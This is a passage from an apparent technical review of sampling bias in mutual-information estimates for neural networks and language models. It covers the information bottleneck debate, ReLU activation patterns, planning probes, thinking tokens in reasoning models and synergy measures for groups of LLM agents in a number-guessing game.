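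Pimentel and Cotterell measured learning curves for four languages, from a single example up to each language's full dataset. For grammatical relations in English, the information estimates from scarce data were negative for BERT and two similar models but positive for fastText, which represents words without context. With more data, the contextual models became more informative than fastText. The negative values depend partly on the learner. Pimentel and Cotterell used a weak prior and replaced the full Bayesian average over weights with the most probable setting, which tends to make predictions overconfident. A stronger prior might have changed how much data the contextual models needed to overtake fastText.

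*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) recommends a small pilot study to decide how many examples are needed to rank two representations. The researcher measures the difference in performance between two probes, puts half that difference into a theoretical bound on the probes' error, and solves for the required training size. This works only if the difference in the pilot is close to the final one. In the digit experiment, the representation that ended up worst would have had a large lead in a pilot with 60 images, so researchers should run the pilot at several training sizes and check whether the learning curves are about to cross.

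## Mutual information inside networks

Probing hidden states for one label cannot show how much of the input a layer retains or how far ahead a model plans. To study questions like these, researchers estimate mutual information between parts of a network, usually with far fewer samples than possible states.

### The information bottleneck dispute

In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck, a theory in which a good representation keeps what an input reveals about a label and discards the rest. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby applied it to neural networks in 2017. Throughout training, they estimated how much information each layer's activations T carried about the input X, written I(X;T), and about the label Y, written I(T;Y). Activations are continuous, so they sorted each unit's output into 30 bins and computed the estimates from the counts.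 Both quantities rose early in training, then I(X;T) slowly fell. They argued that this "compression phase" explains why networks generalize to new data.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied that the compression came from the shape of the units' activation function. The original network used tanh, which flattens near −1 and +1. As the weights grow during training, more activations land in the two end bins, and the binned entropy falls. Saxe and colleagues found that networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, generalized without a compression phase.

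In 2019 Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the true I(X;T) usually can't change. A trained network is deterministic, so if different inputs give different activations, T identifies X exactly. I(X;T) then equals the full entropy of the input at every layer and every stage of training, and it is infinite if the inputs are continuous. They added noise to the units to make the quantity finite and informative, and concluded that a falling binned estimate reflects activations clustering.

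Sampling bias did not affect the original result, because Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby ran the network on all 4,096 combinations of its 12 binary inputs. In any layer that gives each combination its own activations, the true I(X;T) is 12 bits throughout training, and any lower estimate is caused by binning the activations.

### Binning error and sampling error

Suppose a unit's activation is spread evenly over its range. With unlimited data, its entropy is 4.9 bits with 30 bins and 8.2 bits with 300, and it keeps rising as the bins shrink. More data makes the estimate for a given bin width more precise, but it doesn't determine which width is right.

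Binning and sampling cause opposite errors in estimates of the information that units carry about a label. By the data processing inequality, binning can only remove information, while counting from a limited sample usually inflates the estimate. Narrower bins remove less information but inflate the estimate more, because the same sample is spread over many more cells. Five units have 32,768 joint cells with eight bins each, and about 24 million with 30 bins each.

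*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) avoids having to choose bins. Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input, so the units up to any layer form an on/off pattern. Inputs with the same pattern pass through the same linear function. Because the patterns are discrete, the researchers can count how often each one occurs with each label and compute the plug-in mutual information.

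The paper describes I(Y;T) as ill-defined in deterministic networks, but with finitely many labels I(Y;T) can't exceed the label entropy, whereas I(X;T) diverges. I(Y;T) also differs from the information in the pattern, because the activations can carry more or less information about the label than the pattern does.

A deeper layer's pattern includes the patterns of all earlier layers, so the plug-in estimate cannot fall with depth. The estimates rose with depth on all three of the paper's datasets, but this alone is not evidence that the deeper layers learned more about the labels.

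### Four corrections at different occupancies

Estimates made by counting patterns still have sampling bias. To see how severe it is, the researchers report occupancy, the number of distinct patterns in the sample divided by the number of samples. When occupancy is near 1, almost every input has its own pattern.

The data were 2,000 points in a plane from seven classes, 114 breast cancer cases split between two diagnoses, and 10,000 images of handwritten digits reduced to between 2 and 20 dimensions. None of these examples was used in training. The networks had three or five hidden layers of 3 to 50 units, and each was trained from five random seeds.

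Even these tiny networks quickly become too large for the available samples. For digits reduced to ten dimensions, occupancy was 0.12 with three layers of seven units, 0.74 with three layers of 15, and 0.998 with three layers of 50.

The researchers compared the plug-in estimate with four corrections in 138 combinations of dataset, network, input dimension and layer. The table gives average estimates in bits. The 56 combinations with an occupancy above 0.3 include the 19 with an occupancy above 0.9.

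| | Below 0.05 (41 combinations) | Above 0.3 (56) | Above 0.9 (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 1.44 | 2.59 | 2.94 |
| Miller–Madow | 1.33 | −1.15 | −2.46 |
| Grassberger | 1.41 | 2.52 | 2.94 |
| Chao–Shen | 1.41 | 2.45 | 2.89 |
| Chao–Wang–Jost | 1.41 | 2.40 | 2.88 |
| Maximum possible (label entropy) | 3.14 | 2.73 | 2.95 |
| Standard deviation of plug-in between seeds | 0.148 | 0.025 | 0.002 |

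Below 0.05, all five estimates are close. The paper calls the plug-in estimate reliable there because even the largest average correction, 0.114 bits, is smaller than the variation between seeds. However, averaging over five seeds reduces the random variation to about 0.07 bits but leaves the bias unchanged. A difference of 0.1 bits between two networks could therefore be an artefact.

The Miller–Madow estimate becomes negative because the researchers' version assumes that every observed pattern could occur with every label. For ten digits, it subtracts about 6.5 bits times the occupancy. Above an occupancy of about 0.51, it subtracts more than the 3.32 bits that the label contains.

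The other corrections hardly change the estimate because they cancel. The formula for mutual information adds the entropy of the patterns and subtracts that of the pattern–label pairs. If every pattern occurs once, so does every pair, and the two lists of counts are identical. Any correction that depends only on the counts therefore adds the same amount to both entropies, and this amount cancels, leaving only the label entropy. Miller–Madow would do the same if the researchers had applied it to each entropy separately, using the number of distinct outcomes observed. Their version gives negative values, which make the failure obvious, whereas the other corrections return plausible numbers.

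Cancellation also explains why the estimates vary least where the bias is largest. All five seeds used the same test set, so the label entropy left after cancellation was the same for each, and a small error bar at high occupancy is therefore a sign of the bias.

Comparing estimates at different sample sizes can also fail to reveal the bias. For the breast cancer network with three layers of 25 units, increasing the sample from 114 to 569 cases lowered the estimate only from 0.949 to 0.919 bits. Occupancy was still 0.74 with the larger sample, so both estimates were close to the maximum. A researcher who relied on extrapolation might trust the estimate because it barely changed.

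### Merging patterns, and a return to tuning

Since no correction worked at high occupancy, the researchers reduced the number of categories by merging patterns whose linear functions were the same to within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5 and at least ten input dimensions, merging brought the estimate for digit networks with 15 units per layer to between 0.27 and 0.43 bits below the maximum. With 50 units per layer, almost every pattern had a distinct function, and the estimate stayed within 0.004 bits of the maximum.

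Merging can only lower the true information, but the plug-in estimate from the merged patterns can still be too high. The tolerance also brings back a choice much like bin width. Changing the tolerance from 0.3 to 0.5 moved the estimate by up to 0.3 bits.

Bin width can reverse a comparison. The researchers ranked 15 digit networks by their pattern estimates and by binned estimates with a Miller–Madow correction. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 with eight bins per unit, −0.57 with 16 and −0.89 with 30. Without the correction, it stayed above 0.8 for all three bin counts. With many bins, the corrected values mostly reflected the size of the correction.

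Estimators that avoid counting can also fail. In five of the breast cancer networks, between 23% and 78% of the cases had exactly the same final activations. For these networks, a standard nearest-neighbour estimator, which infers information from the distances between points, returned zero or nearly zero, while the pattern estimates were between 0.39 and 0.91 bits.

### Information without learning

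A high estimate can be accurate without being evidence of learning. The researchers retrained some networks on randomly shuffled labels, then measured how much information the patterns carried about the true labels. The table shows the results for the points in a plane, whose labels have an entropy of 2.64 bits.

| Units in each of three layers | Training labels | Accuracy on true labels | Occupancy | Information about true labels (bits) |
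|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Correct | 97.9% | 0.030 | 1.95 |
| 5 | Shuffled | 19.6% | 0.022 | 1.41 |
| 25 | Correct | 99.5% | 0.304 | 2.54 |
| 25 | Shuffled | 15.9% | 0.245 | 2.43 |

The wider network's patterns carried 2.43 bits about labels that it predicted no better than chance. Sampling bias probably accounts for little of this. The occupancy of 0.245 means there are about four points per pattern, and in a network of the same design trained on correct labels, using five times as many points lowered the estimate by only 0.02 bits. Most of the information is real because the units divide the plane into hundreds of small regions, and each class occupies a compact area, so most regions fall mainly within one class. Knowing the region therefore usually reveals the class, even though the network never learned to use this information.

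A permutation null, with labels shuffled after training, measures sampling bias. Shuffling the labels before training instead measures how much information an untrained or mistrained network already carries. Compared with this baseline, training on correct labels added 0.54 bits in the narrow network and 0.10 in the wide one, although the wide network was more accurate. A better estimator would not change that result much, because the quantity being estimated doesn't measure learning.

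The counting problem is far worse in large language models. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* notes that in convolutional and residual networks, nearly every data point has its own pattern. Most language models are transformers, which are residual networks.

### Planning: few codes and many samples

*Internal Planning in Language Models* avoids high occupancy by compressing hidden states before counting. The paper trains small GPT-style models and a second network that assigns each group of hidden states to one of a fixed number of codes. It then estimates the mutual information between the code for everything the model computed on the prompt and the code for the model's final-layer state at each later token. If the model plans ahead, the prompt code should carry information about states several tokens later.

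The results depended on the task. When the task was to generate sentences from an artificial grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. When the task was to find a path through a graph, the information stayed high, and on short paths the computation on the prompt carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. The models also retained information about correct paths they didn't use. A model trained to predict the next token carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about an unrelated decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on long paths.

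The first-order formula shows how much data this approach needs. In the experiment on web text, one variable had 1,024 codes and the other had 64. If all combinations are possible, the bias is (1,023 × 63)/(2N) nats, or about 46,500/N bits. Keeping it below 0.01 bits takes about 4.6 million samples, which is feasible with web text.

The paper compares the plug-in estimate with a Panzeri–Treves correction and with Paninski's estimator, and reports essentially identical values. The plug-in estimate of mutual information is biased upward, but the printed formula adds the bias term instead of subtracting it, which would double the error. Even if the code follows the formula, the close agreement between the estimates suggests that the term was too small to matter.

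Any remaining bias of similar size at every token would make the information seem to fade more slowly than it does, exaggerating the planning horizon. Bias that added the same amount to both the unused path and the decoy would pull their ratio toward 1, so the true ratio would be higher than reported.

The codes also discard detail that no number of samples can restore. The paper therefore compares values only within one experiment and doesn't treat them as the total information in the hidden states.

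### Long-range information in text

In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) studied how much distant parts of a text reveal about each other, because a language model needs enough memory to carry that information forward. They measured two quantities, which bias affects differently.

The first is the mutual information between two tokens a given distance apart, which they estimated by counting tokens and pairs with Grassberger's correction. Some upward bias remains after the correction, because the number of possible pairs is the square of the vocabulary size. This bias matters little at short distances, but at long distances, where the true information approaches zero, it makes the estimates level off above zero, which looks like long-range dependence.

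Chen and colleagues removed the plateau by fitting the curve

I(d) = A × d^(−α) + C

where d is the distance and C is the bias, then subtracting C. The corrected points fall on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, as a power law should. This is weaker evidence for a power law than it looks, because the fit chose C to make the points follow one. A permutation null would estimate the bias without assuming any shape for the curve.

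The second quantity is the mutual information between the two halves of a passage, which can't be estimated by counting because long passages never repeat. Chen and colleagues instead used the difference of cross-entropies that McAllester and Stratos proposed, calculating how much better Llama 3.1 405B predicts the second half when given the first. The estimate grew as a power of the passage length across thousands of tokens.

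This estimate relies only slightly on counting. Llama treats any input as the start of a text, so its predictions for the first tokens of the second half are inaccurate. Chen and colleagues corrected for this at the first two tokens with Grassberger's estimator. The correction changed the results for short passages but made almost no difference for long ones.

Errors in the language model matter more, and adding samples doesn't reduce them. Predicting the second half from the first becomes harder as the passage grows, so the model probably misses more of the information in long passages. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model and DeepSeek-V3 both gave lower estimates than the largest Llama for long passages. Chen and colleagues conclude that the true information probably grows faster than their estimates.

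### Neural estimators

Neural estimators work directly on continuous, high-dimensional data. They train a network, called a critic, to distinguish real pairs of X and Y from pairs that combine an X with the wrong Y. The better the critic can tell them apart, the more information the variables must share. InfoNCE, a widely used version, trains the critic to pick the Y that belongs with a given X from a batch, so its estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128.

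Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, studied the effect of limited data. They generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables from ten hidden dimensions, with a true mutual information of 4 bits, and trained critics on either 256 or 16,384 pairs. The estimate on the training pairs rose past 4 bits with no visible change in the curve, while the estimate on held-out pairs rose at first, then collapsed and even became negative.

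The critic can memorize its 256 training pairs, just as a probe with more dimensions than examples can memorize its training data. Many earlier tests of neural estimators did not reveal this because they used freshly generated data at every training step.

Abdelaleem and colleagues propose stopping training when the held-out estimate peaks, but reporting the training estimate from that point. The reported value is neither an upper nor a lower bound. To check it, they repeat the procedure on subsamples as small as a tenth of the data and extrapolate. If the estimates don't lie close to a straight line, they report that the estimation failed.

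With 256 pairs, this procedure came very close to the true value of 4 bits. For 16,384 pairs of distorted images that shared only the identity of a digit, it gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, compared with a true value of about 3.3.

The method succeeded because ten dimensions accounted for all the dependence between the variables. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 100 hidden dimensions, the estimate from about 100,000 samples captured only part of the information. With 500 dimensions, the estimate was still far too low. They estimate that the required sample size grows with the square of the number of hidden dimensions, divided by the information. A researcher who applies a neural estimator to a language model's hidden states usually doesn't know how many dimensions account for the dependence.

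More data can make an estimate worse. When the true value was 8 bits, InfoNCE stayed near its limit of 7 bits. SMILE, an estimator without that limit, greatly overestimated the information as the sample grew. A version of SMILE that adds noise to the critic's internal representations and penalizes overly precise ones stayed accurate.

Subsample estimates can fall on a straight line and still be biased, because an estimate stuck at the highest value the method can return is also stable, as in the ReLU networks. Researchers should therefore also check how close the estimate is to that maximum.

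### Information peaks at thinking tokens

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, measured the mutual information between a reasoning model's hidden state and the correct answer at each step of the model's output. They used 12,000 competition mathematics problems and six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The mutual information was low and stable at most steps but rose sharply at a few. The hidden states at these peaks mostly corresponded to words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", which Qian and colleagues call thinking tokens.

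Their estimator, the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), measures whether pairs of samples with similar hidden states also tend to have similar answers, using similarity functions that the researcher chooses. Its values are not in bits or nats. With suitable functions, HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent, but the size of a nonzero value depends on the function and on the scale of the hidden states. The average value was 0.06 for one 70-billion-parameter reasoning model and 4.04 for a 32-billion-parameter one, but this 67-fold difference is not evidence that the smaller model's hidden states contained more information about the answers.

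HSIC also needs many pairs of hidden states and answers, and its most common estimate has an upward bias that shrinks as the number of pairs grows. The hidden states of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the study have 4,096 dimensions. Each plotted curve is for a single problem with only one correct answer, so the values mean little unless the reader knows what the separate samples were and how many there were.

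The rule for identifying peaks would find some in pure noise. A step counts as a peak if its value exceeds the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. Independent values from a normal distribution exceed this threshold 0.35% of the time, and values from an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail, exceed it 4.8% of the time. The six models had peaks at 0.5% to 4.8% of steps, so their rarity is weak evidence that anything special happens at those steps.

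Noise is a less plausible explanation for why the peaks occur at particular kinds of token. They may occur there because hidden states at words such as "Wait" resemble the representations of mathematical answers in general. A researcher could test this by pairing each solution with the answer to a different problem. If the peaks remained at the same words, they would not reflect information about the correct answer.

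Qian and colleagues also prove that a model's error rate has tighter bounds when its hidden states carry more information about the answer. The theorem concerns the information that each step adds beyond all earlier steps, measured in bits or nats. HSIC values for individual steps can't be used as a substitute, because several peaks could all reflect the same information.

Qian and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on the estimator. When they prevented the models from producing thinking tokens, the models' reasoning became much worse, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens had little effect. This is good evidence that thinking tokens matter for reasoning, whether or not the hidden states behind them carry an unusual amount of information about the answer.

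## Synergy between language-model agents

When several language-model agents share a task, researchers may ask whether the group is more than a collection of individuals. One precise version of this question is whether the agents' states jointly give information that no single state gives, which is called synergy. Synergy is calculated by subtracting mutual information estimates that have unequal biases, so unrelated agents can appear synergistic when the record is short.

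### Partial information decomposition

Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin, and the target is the exclusive or (XOR) of the results: 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Either coin alone gives no information about the target, but together they give 1 bit, all of it synergistic. If both agents instead report the same toss, and the target is its result, each gives the full bit, so the information is redundant.

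Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information that two sources give about a target into four parts:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundancy + unique part of X₁ + unique part of X₂ + synergy

The information one source gives by itself, such as I(X₁;Y), is its unique part plus the redundancy. Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that this gives three equations for four unknowns, so the researcher has to define one part separately. A common definition, minimum mutual information (MMI), sets the redundancy to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). Synergy is then the joint information minus the larger of the two.

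Different definitions of synergy can give different values even with unlimited data. If the target is 1 only when both coins show 1, the coins together give 0.81 bits about the target and each alone gives 0.31. The synergy is 0.50 bits under MMI, but 0.31 under a definition based on how much one could disclose about the target while revealing nothing about either coin. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) also describes measures that don't require a definition of redundancy, such as O-information, but these show only whether synergy or redundancy dominates.

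### The guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looks for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know the size of the group. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 55, the agents can't succeed by all guessing the same number, because ten guesses of 5 add up to 50 and ten guesses of 6 add up to 60.

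Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. Plain agents received only the instructions, which recommended a binary search. Persona agents also received a description of a fictional person to play. Theory-of-mind (ToM) agents received a persona and were asked to consider what the other agents might guess. The success rate did not differ significantly between the conditions.

A game ends when the group succeeds, so many records are short. About 23% of the groups finished before round 10. Riedl measured each guess as a deviation from an equal share of the target and, to limit the number of possible states, recorded only whether that deviation was in the lower or upper half of the values. Riedl also converted the group error, the total minus the target, to a binary variable.

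Riedl applied three tests for emergence:

- **Emergence capacity** is the synergy between two agents' current states about their joint next state. Each group's score is the median over all pairs.
- **The coalition test** takes the information that three agents' states give about the next group error, called I₃, and subtracts the information from the best pair among them. Each group's score, G₃, is the median over all triplets.
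- **The practical criterion** takes the information that the current group error gives about the next one, and subtracts the information that each of the ten agents gives about it.

### The direction and size of the bias

Let N be the number of transitions from one round to the next. Two binary agents have four joint states in each round. By the first-order formula for mutual information, the current states of two unrelated agents appear to carry 3 × 3/(2N) = 9/(2N) nats about their joint next state when taken together, and 1 × 3/(2N) = 3/(2N) each when taken separately. Under MMI, synergy is the joint estimate minus the larger of the two single estimates. That larger estimate averages about 4.3/(2N) by chance, so synergy is inflated by about 4.7/(2N). With I_min, Riedl's main definition of redundancy, the inflation is between 3/(2N) and about 4.7/(2N).

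For the practical criterion, the group error and each agent are binary, so every term has a bias of 1/(2N). The criterion subtracts ten of these terms from an eleventh, so its bias is −9/(2N).

| Quantity | First-order bias | N = 10 (nats) | N = 20 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair's information about its joint next state | 9/2N | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| One agent's information about the same state | 3/2N | 0.15 | 0.075 |
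| Pairwise synergy | 3/2N to 4.7/2N | 0.15 to 0.24 | 0.075 to 0.12 |
| I₃ | 7/2N | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| G₃ | At most 4/2N | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Practical criterion | −9/2N | −0.45 | −0.225 |

The formula is approximate for so few rounds, but the figures are about right. For ten transitions between independent, equally likely states, the exact average for the pair is 0.48 nats.

Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, found the same imbalance in simulated neurons. The bias of synergy grew much faster than the bias of redundancy as they added response categories, and in some short recordings it made synergy look larger than redundancy when the reverse was true. Their corrections worked reliably when the number of samples exceeded 4 × S × R², where S is the number of target states and R is the number of states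 per source. For Riedl's pairs, this threshold is 64 transitions with two bins and 324 with three.

The bias in a synergy estimate can be larger than the synergy. *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026) reports that correcting for the bias reduced the average synergy estimate for recordings from a human visual area from about 73 bits to 24.

For the practical criterion, Riedl reports scores after subtracting the median of a permutation null. The median score was 0.19 on the original data, 0.07 after removing each agent's linear trend over time, and 0.11 after removing the behaviour of a simulated agent that follows a binary search. All three are smaller than the bias at 20 transitions, whether the scores are in bits or nats. Because the bias is downward, it can't by itself make an uncorrected score positive, but the accuracy of the corrected scores depends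 on the accuracy of the null.

The correction sometimes contributed most of the score. A binary group error can provide at most 1 bit of information about its next value, so no uncorrected score can exceed 1. The largest corrected score was 4.88, so subtracting a strongly negative null added at least 3.88. Very short games can produce such nulls because each of the ten agents can appear, by chance, to predict the group error. Riedl's significance tests used ranks, which limit the influence of these extreme values.

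### Smoothing and other estimators

Riedl also used Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half an observation to every cell of the table. The pair test has 16 cells, so smoothing adds eight imaginary observations to the 10 or 20 real ones. When the agents are unrelated, this reduces the bias of the joint information by about two thirds at N = 10 and by half at N = 20.

Smoothing also reduces estimates of real dependence. If the current joint state fully determines the next one, and each of the four states occurs five times, the true mutual information is 1.39 nats but the smoothed estimate is only 0.63. The underestimate is larger in shorter games, so smoothing doesn't make estimates from games of different lengths comparable.

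As a further check, Riedl combined MMI with the Miller–Madow correction. The share of groups with significant emergence capacity fell from about 32% to 20%, but the combined result for all groups remained highly significant. Riedl describes MMI as conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but the equations imply the opposite, because overestimating redundancy also overestimates synergy, which equals I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) + redundancy.

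### What the shuffles test

A null computed from a group's own data has the same number of rounds and nearly the same bias, so it protects the tests against bias much better than smoothing does. Lorenz and colleagues found that subtracting shuffled values usually left synergy estimates slightly too low when there were enough samples. Sampling bias alone is therefore unlikely to explain the positive results on emergence capacity.

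The meaning of a positive result depends on what the shuffle destroys. Riedl's row shuffle exchanges guesses between agents within each round, which breaks the link between an agent and its habits but preserves the group total. The paper describes the column shuffle in two different ways. According to the main text, it preserves each agent's own dynamics and disrupts the alignment between agents. According to the appendix, it reorders the rounds for all agents together, in blocks of two, which keeps the agents aligned but disrupts their dynamics.

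The difference matters because agents can pass the capacity test without interacting. Suppose two agents ignore each other, and each repeats its previous state 90% of the time. Each agent's current state gives 0.53 bits about the pair's next state, and the two together give 1.06 bits. I_min and MMI both classify 0.53 of those bits as synergy, although each agent's state predicts only its own future. A shuffle that preserved each agent's dynamics would keep this false synergy in the null, so it would not count as evidence of synergy. The shuffle in the appendix would remove much of it from the null, so the agents could appear synergistic.

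This problem comes from the definition of redundancy, so more rounds would not solve it. BROJA, the definition that Lorenz and colleagues mainly use, is additive for independent systems and would assign zero synergy to these two agents. Replacing I_min with MMI is a weak robustness check because both fail in the same way.

Results for a weaker model are consistent with this concern. Groups of Llama-3.1-8B agents solved the game only about 10% of the time and mostly oscillated between totals that were too high and too low, but their combined result for emergence capacity was highly significant. Riedl concludes that the emergence in these groups was mostly spurious and reflected predictability over time.

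The practical criterion can also be positive without interaction. For example, ten independent agents could make normally distributed guesses with a correlation of 0.8 from one round to the next. After sorting into two bins, the group error contains 0.19 nats of information about its next value and each agent contains 0.013, so the criterion is about +0.05 nats. In the game, the agents also receive the sign of the group error as feedback, which makes the next error more predictable even if no agent thinks about the others. Riedl's comparison with binary-search agents addresses this, but only for one fixed way of responding to feedback.

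### Many groups, few significant ones

About 3.5% of the GPT-4.1 groups had a p-value below 0.05 on the practical criterion, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Riedl combined all the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms, and obtained a combined p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. For Llama-3.1-8B, a similar share of groups (3.3%) was significant, but the combined p-value was 1.

The GPT-4.1 result must therefore come mainly from moderately low p-values in many groups, or from p-values of exactly zero, which would make Fisher's total infinite. A p-value can be zero if the researcher doesn't count the real data as one of the possible orders. Publishing the full distribution of p-values would show which explanation is right.

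Riedl also repeated the test on only the early rounds, which gives every group the same number of transitions. With 15 rounds, the combined p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, and the Plain and ToM conditions were significant separately. With 10 rounds, only ToM was significant, at p = 0.028, and it would not be significant after correcting for testing three conditions. The evidence from games of equal length is much weaker, but this doesn't refute the longer analysis, because shorter records make real effects harder to detect.

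### Comparisons between conditions

On the project's web page, Riedl (2026) writes that both the practical criterion and emergence capacity are significantly elevated under ToM. The tests in the paper show the weakest evidence there:

| Test against the null | Plain | Persona | ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion above zero, trend removed (p) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
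| Emergence capacity above zero, three bins (p) | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |

The main evidence that ToM changes coordination is a higher I₃, which suggests that the agents' states predict the group error better. The original comparison used smoothed values without subtracting a null. Differences in game length could distort the comparison, although the share of groups that finished before round 10 was similar in all conditions (20% to 25%).

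Differences between the agents are a more serious problem. If three agents always move together, they have two joint states and the bias of I₃ is 1/(2N). If they vary independently, they have eight joint states and the bias is 7/(2N). At 20 transitions, the difference is 0.15 nats, and smoothing removes only about half of it. ToM agents differed from one another the most, so their I₃ could be higher even if they predicted the group error no better than other agents did.

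Riedl and Rosas later reported a version of I₃ divided by the entropy of the group error. It was indistinguishable from zero in the Plain and Persona conditions and much higher under ToM (p = 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴). Since an uncorrected estimate can't be negative and would average above zero in short games, they presumably corrected these values with a null. If each group's null kept that group's combinations of agent states, the new result is much better evidence for an effect of ToM than the original comparison.

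The finding that agents took on different roles doesn't depend on entropy estimates. Riedl fitted statistical models to the guesses and tested whether allowing for stable differences between agents improved the fit. Such differences were more common with personas and most common in the theory-of-mind (ToM) condition.

Riedl's analysis of performance used synergy and redundancy estimates from exactly ten rounds, so differences in game length can't bias it. Neither measure predicted success alone, but their interaction did (p = 0.014). Ten rounds give only nine transitions, so the estimates for any one group are very noisy. The formula for synergy also includes redundancy, so an error in the redundancy estimate affects both measures. The result needs replication with longer games or a different definition of redundancy.

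### Should claims of emergence rest on information decomposition?

Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They apply this criterion to parts of a single model, groups of agents, and teams of people and AI. They say "synergy" currently means different things in different fields, which makes claims about it hard to compare or dispute.

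Their reporting guidelines address many of the problems in the original study. They warn that errors compound in synergy estimates and that plug-in mutual information inflates those estimates. They call for a matched null in each condition, the number of samples relative to the number of states, and a second definition of redundancy that can give a different result from the first. They also recommend testing the whole procedure on cases with known answers, including one where MMI and BROJA differ. They wrongly describe plug-in entropies as biased upward, when the bias is downward.

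The proposal makes claims of emergence more precise, but they still depend on the researcher's choices. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict and over what interval, or how to define redundancy. They also accept simpler measures as complements and present the decomposition mainly as a way to interpret them.

Simpler measures can also reveal a lack of coordination. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared people with several language models in the same game, in groups of 2 to 17. When players learned the size of the error, human groups corrected about 77% of it on average in the next round, while model groups overshot by correcting about 139%. In large groups, 19% of human players kept the same guess for an entire game, which made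 the total easier for the others to adjust. No model condition had any such players. These measures are slopes and proportions, so they don't have the plug-in bias of entropy estimates.
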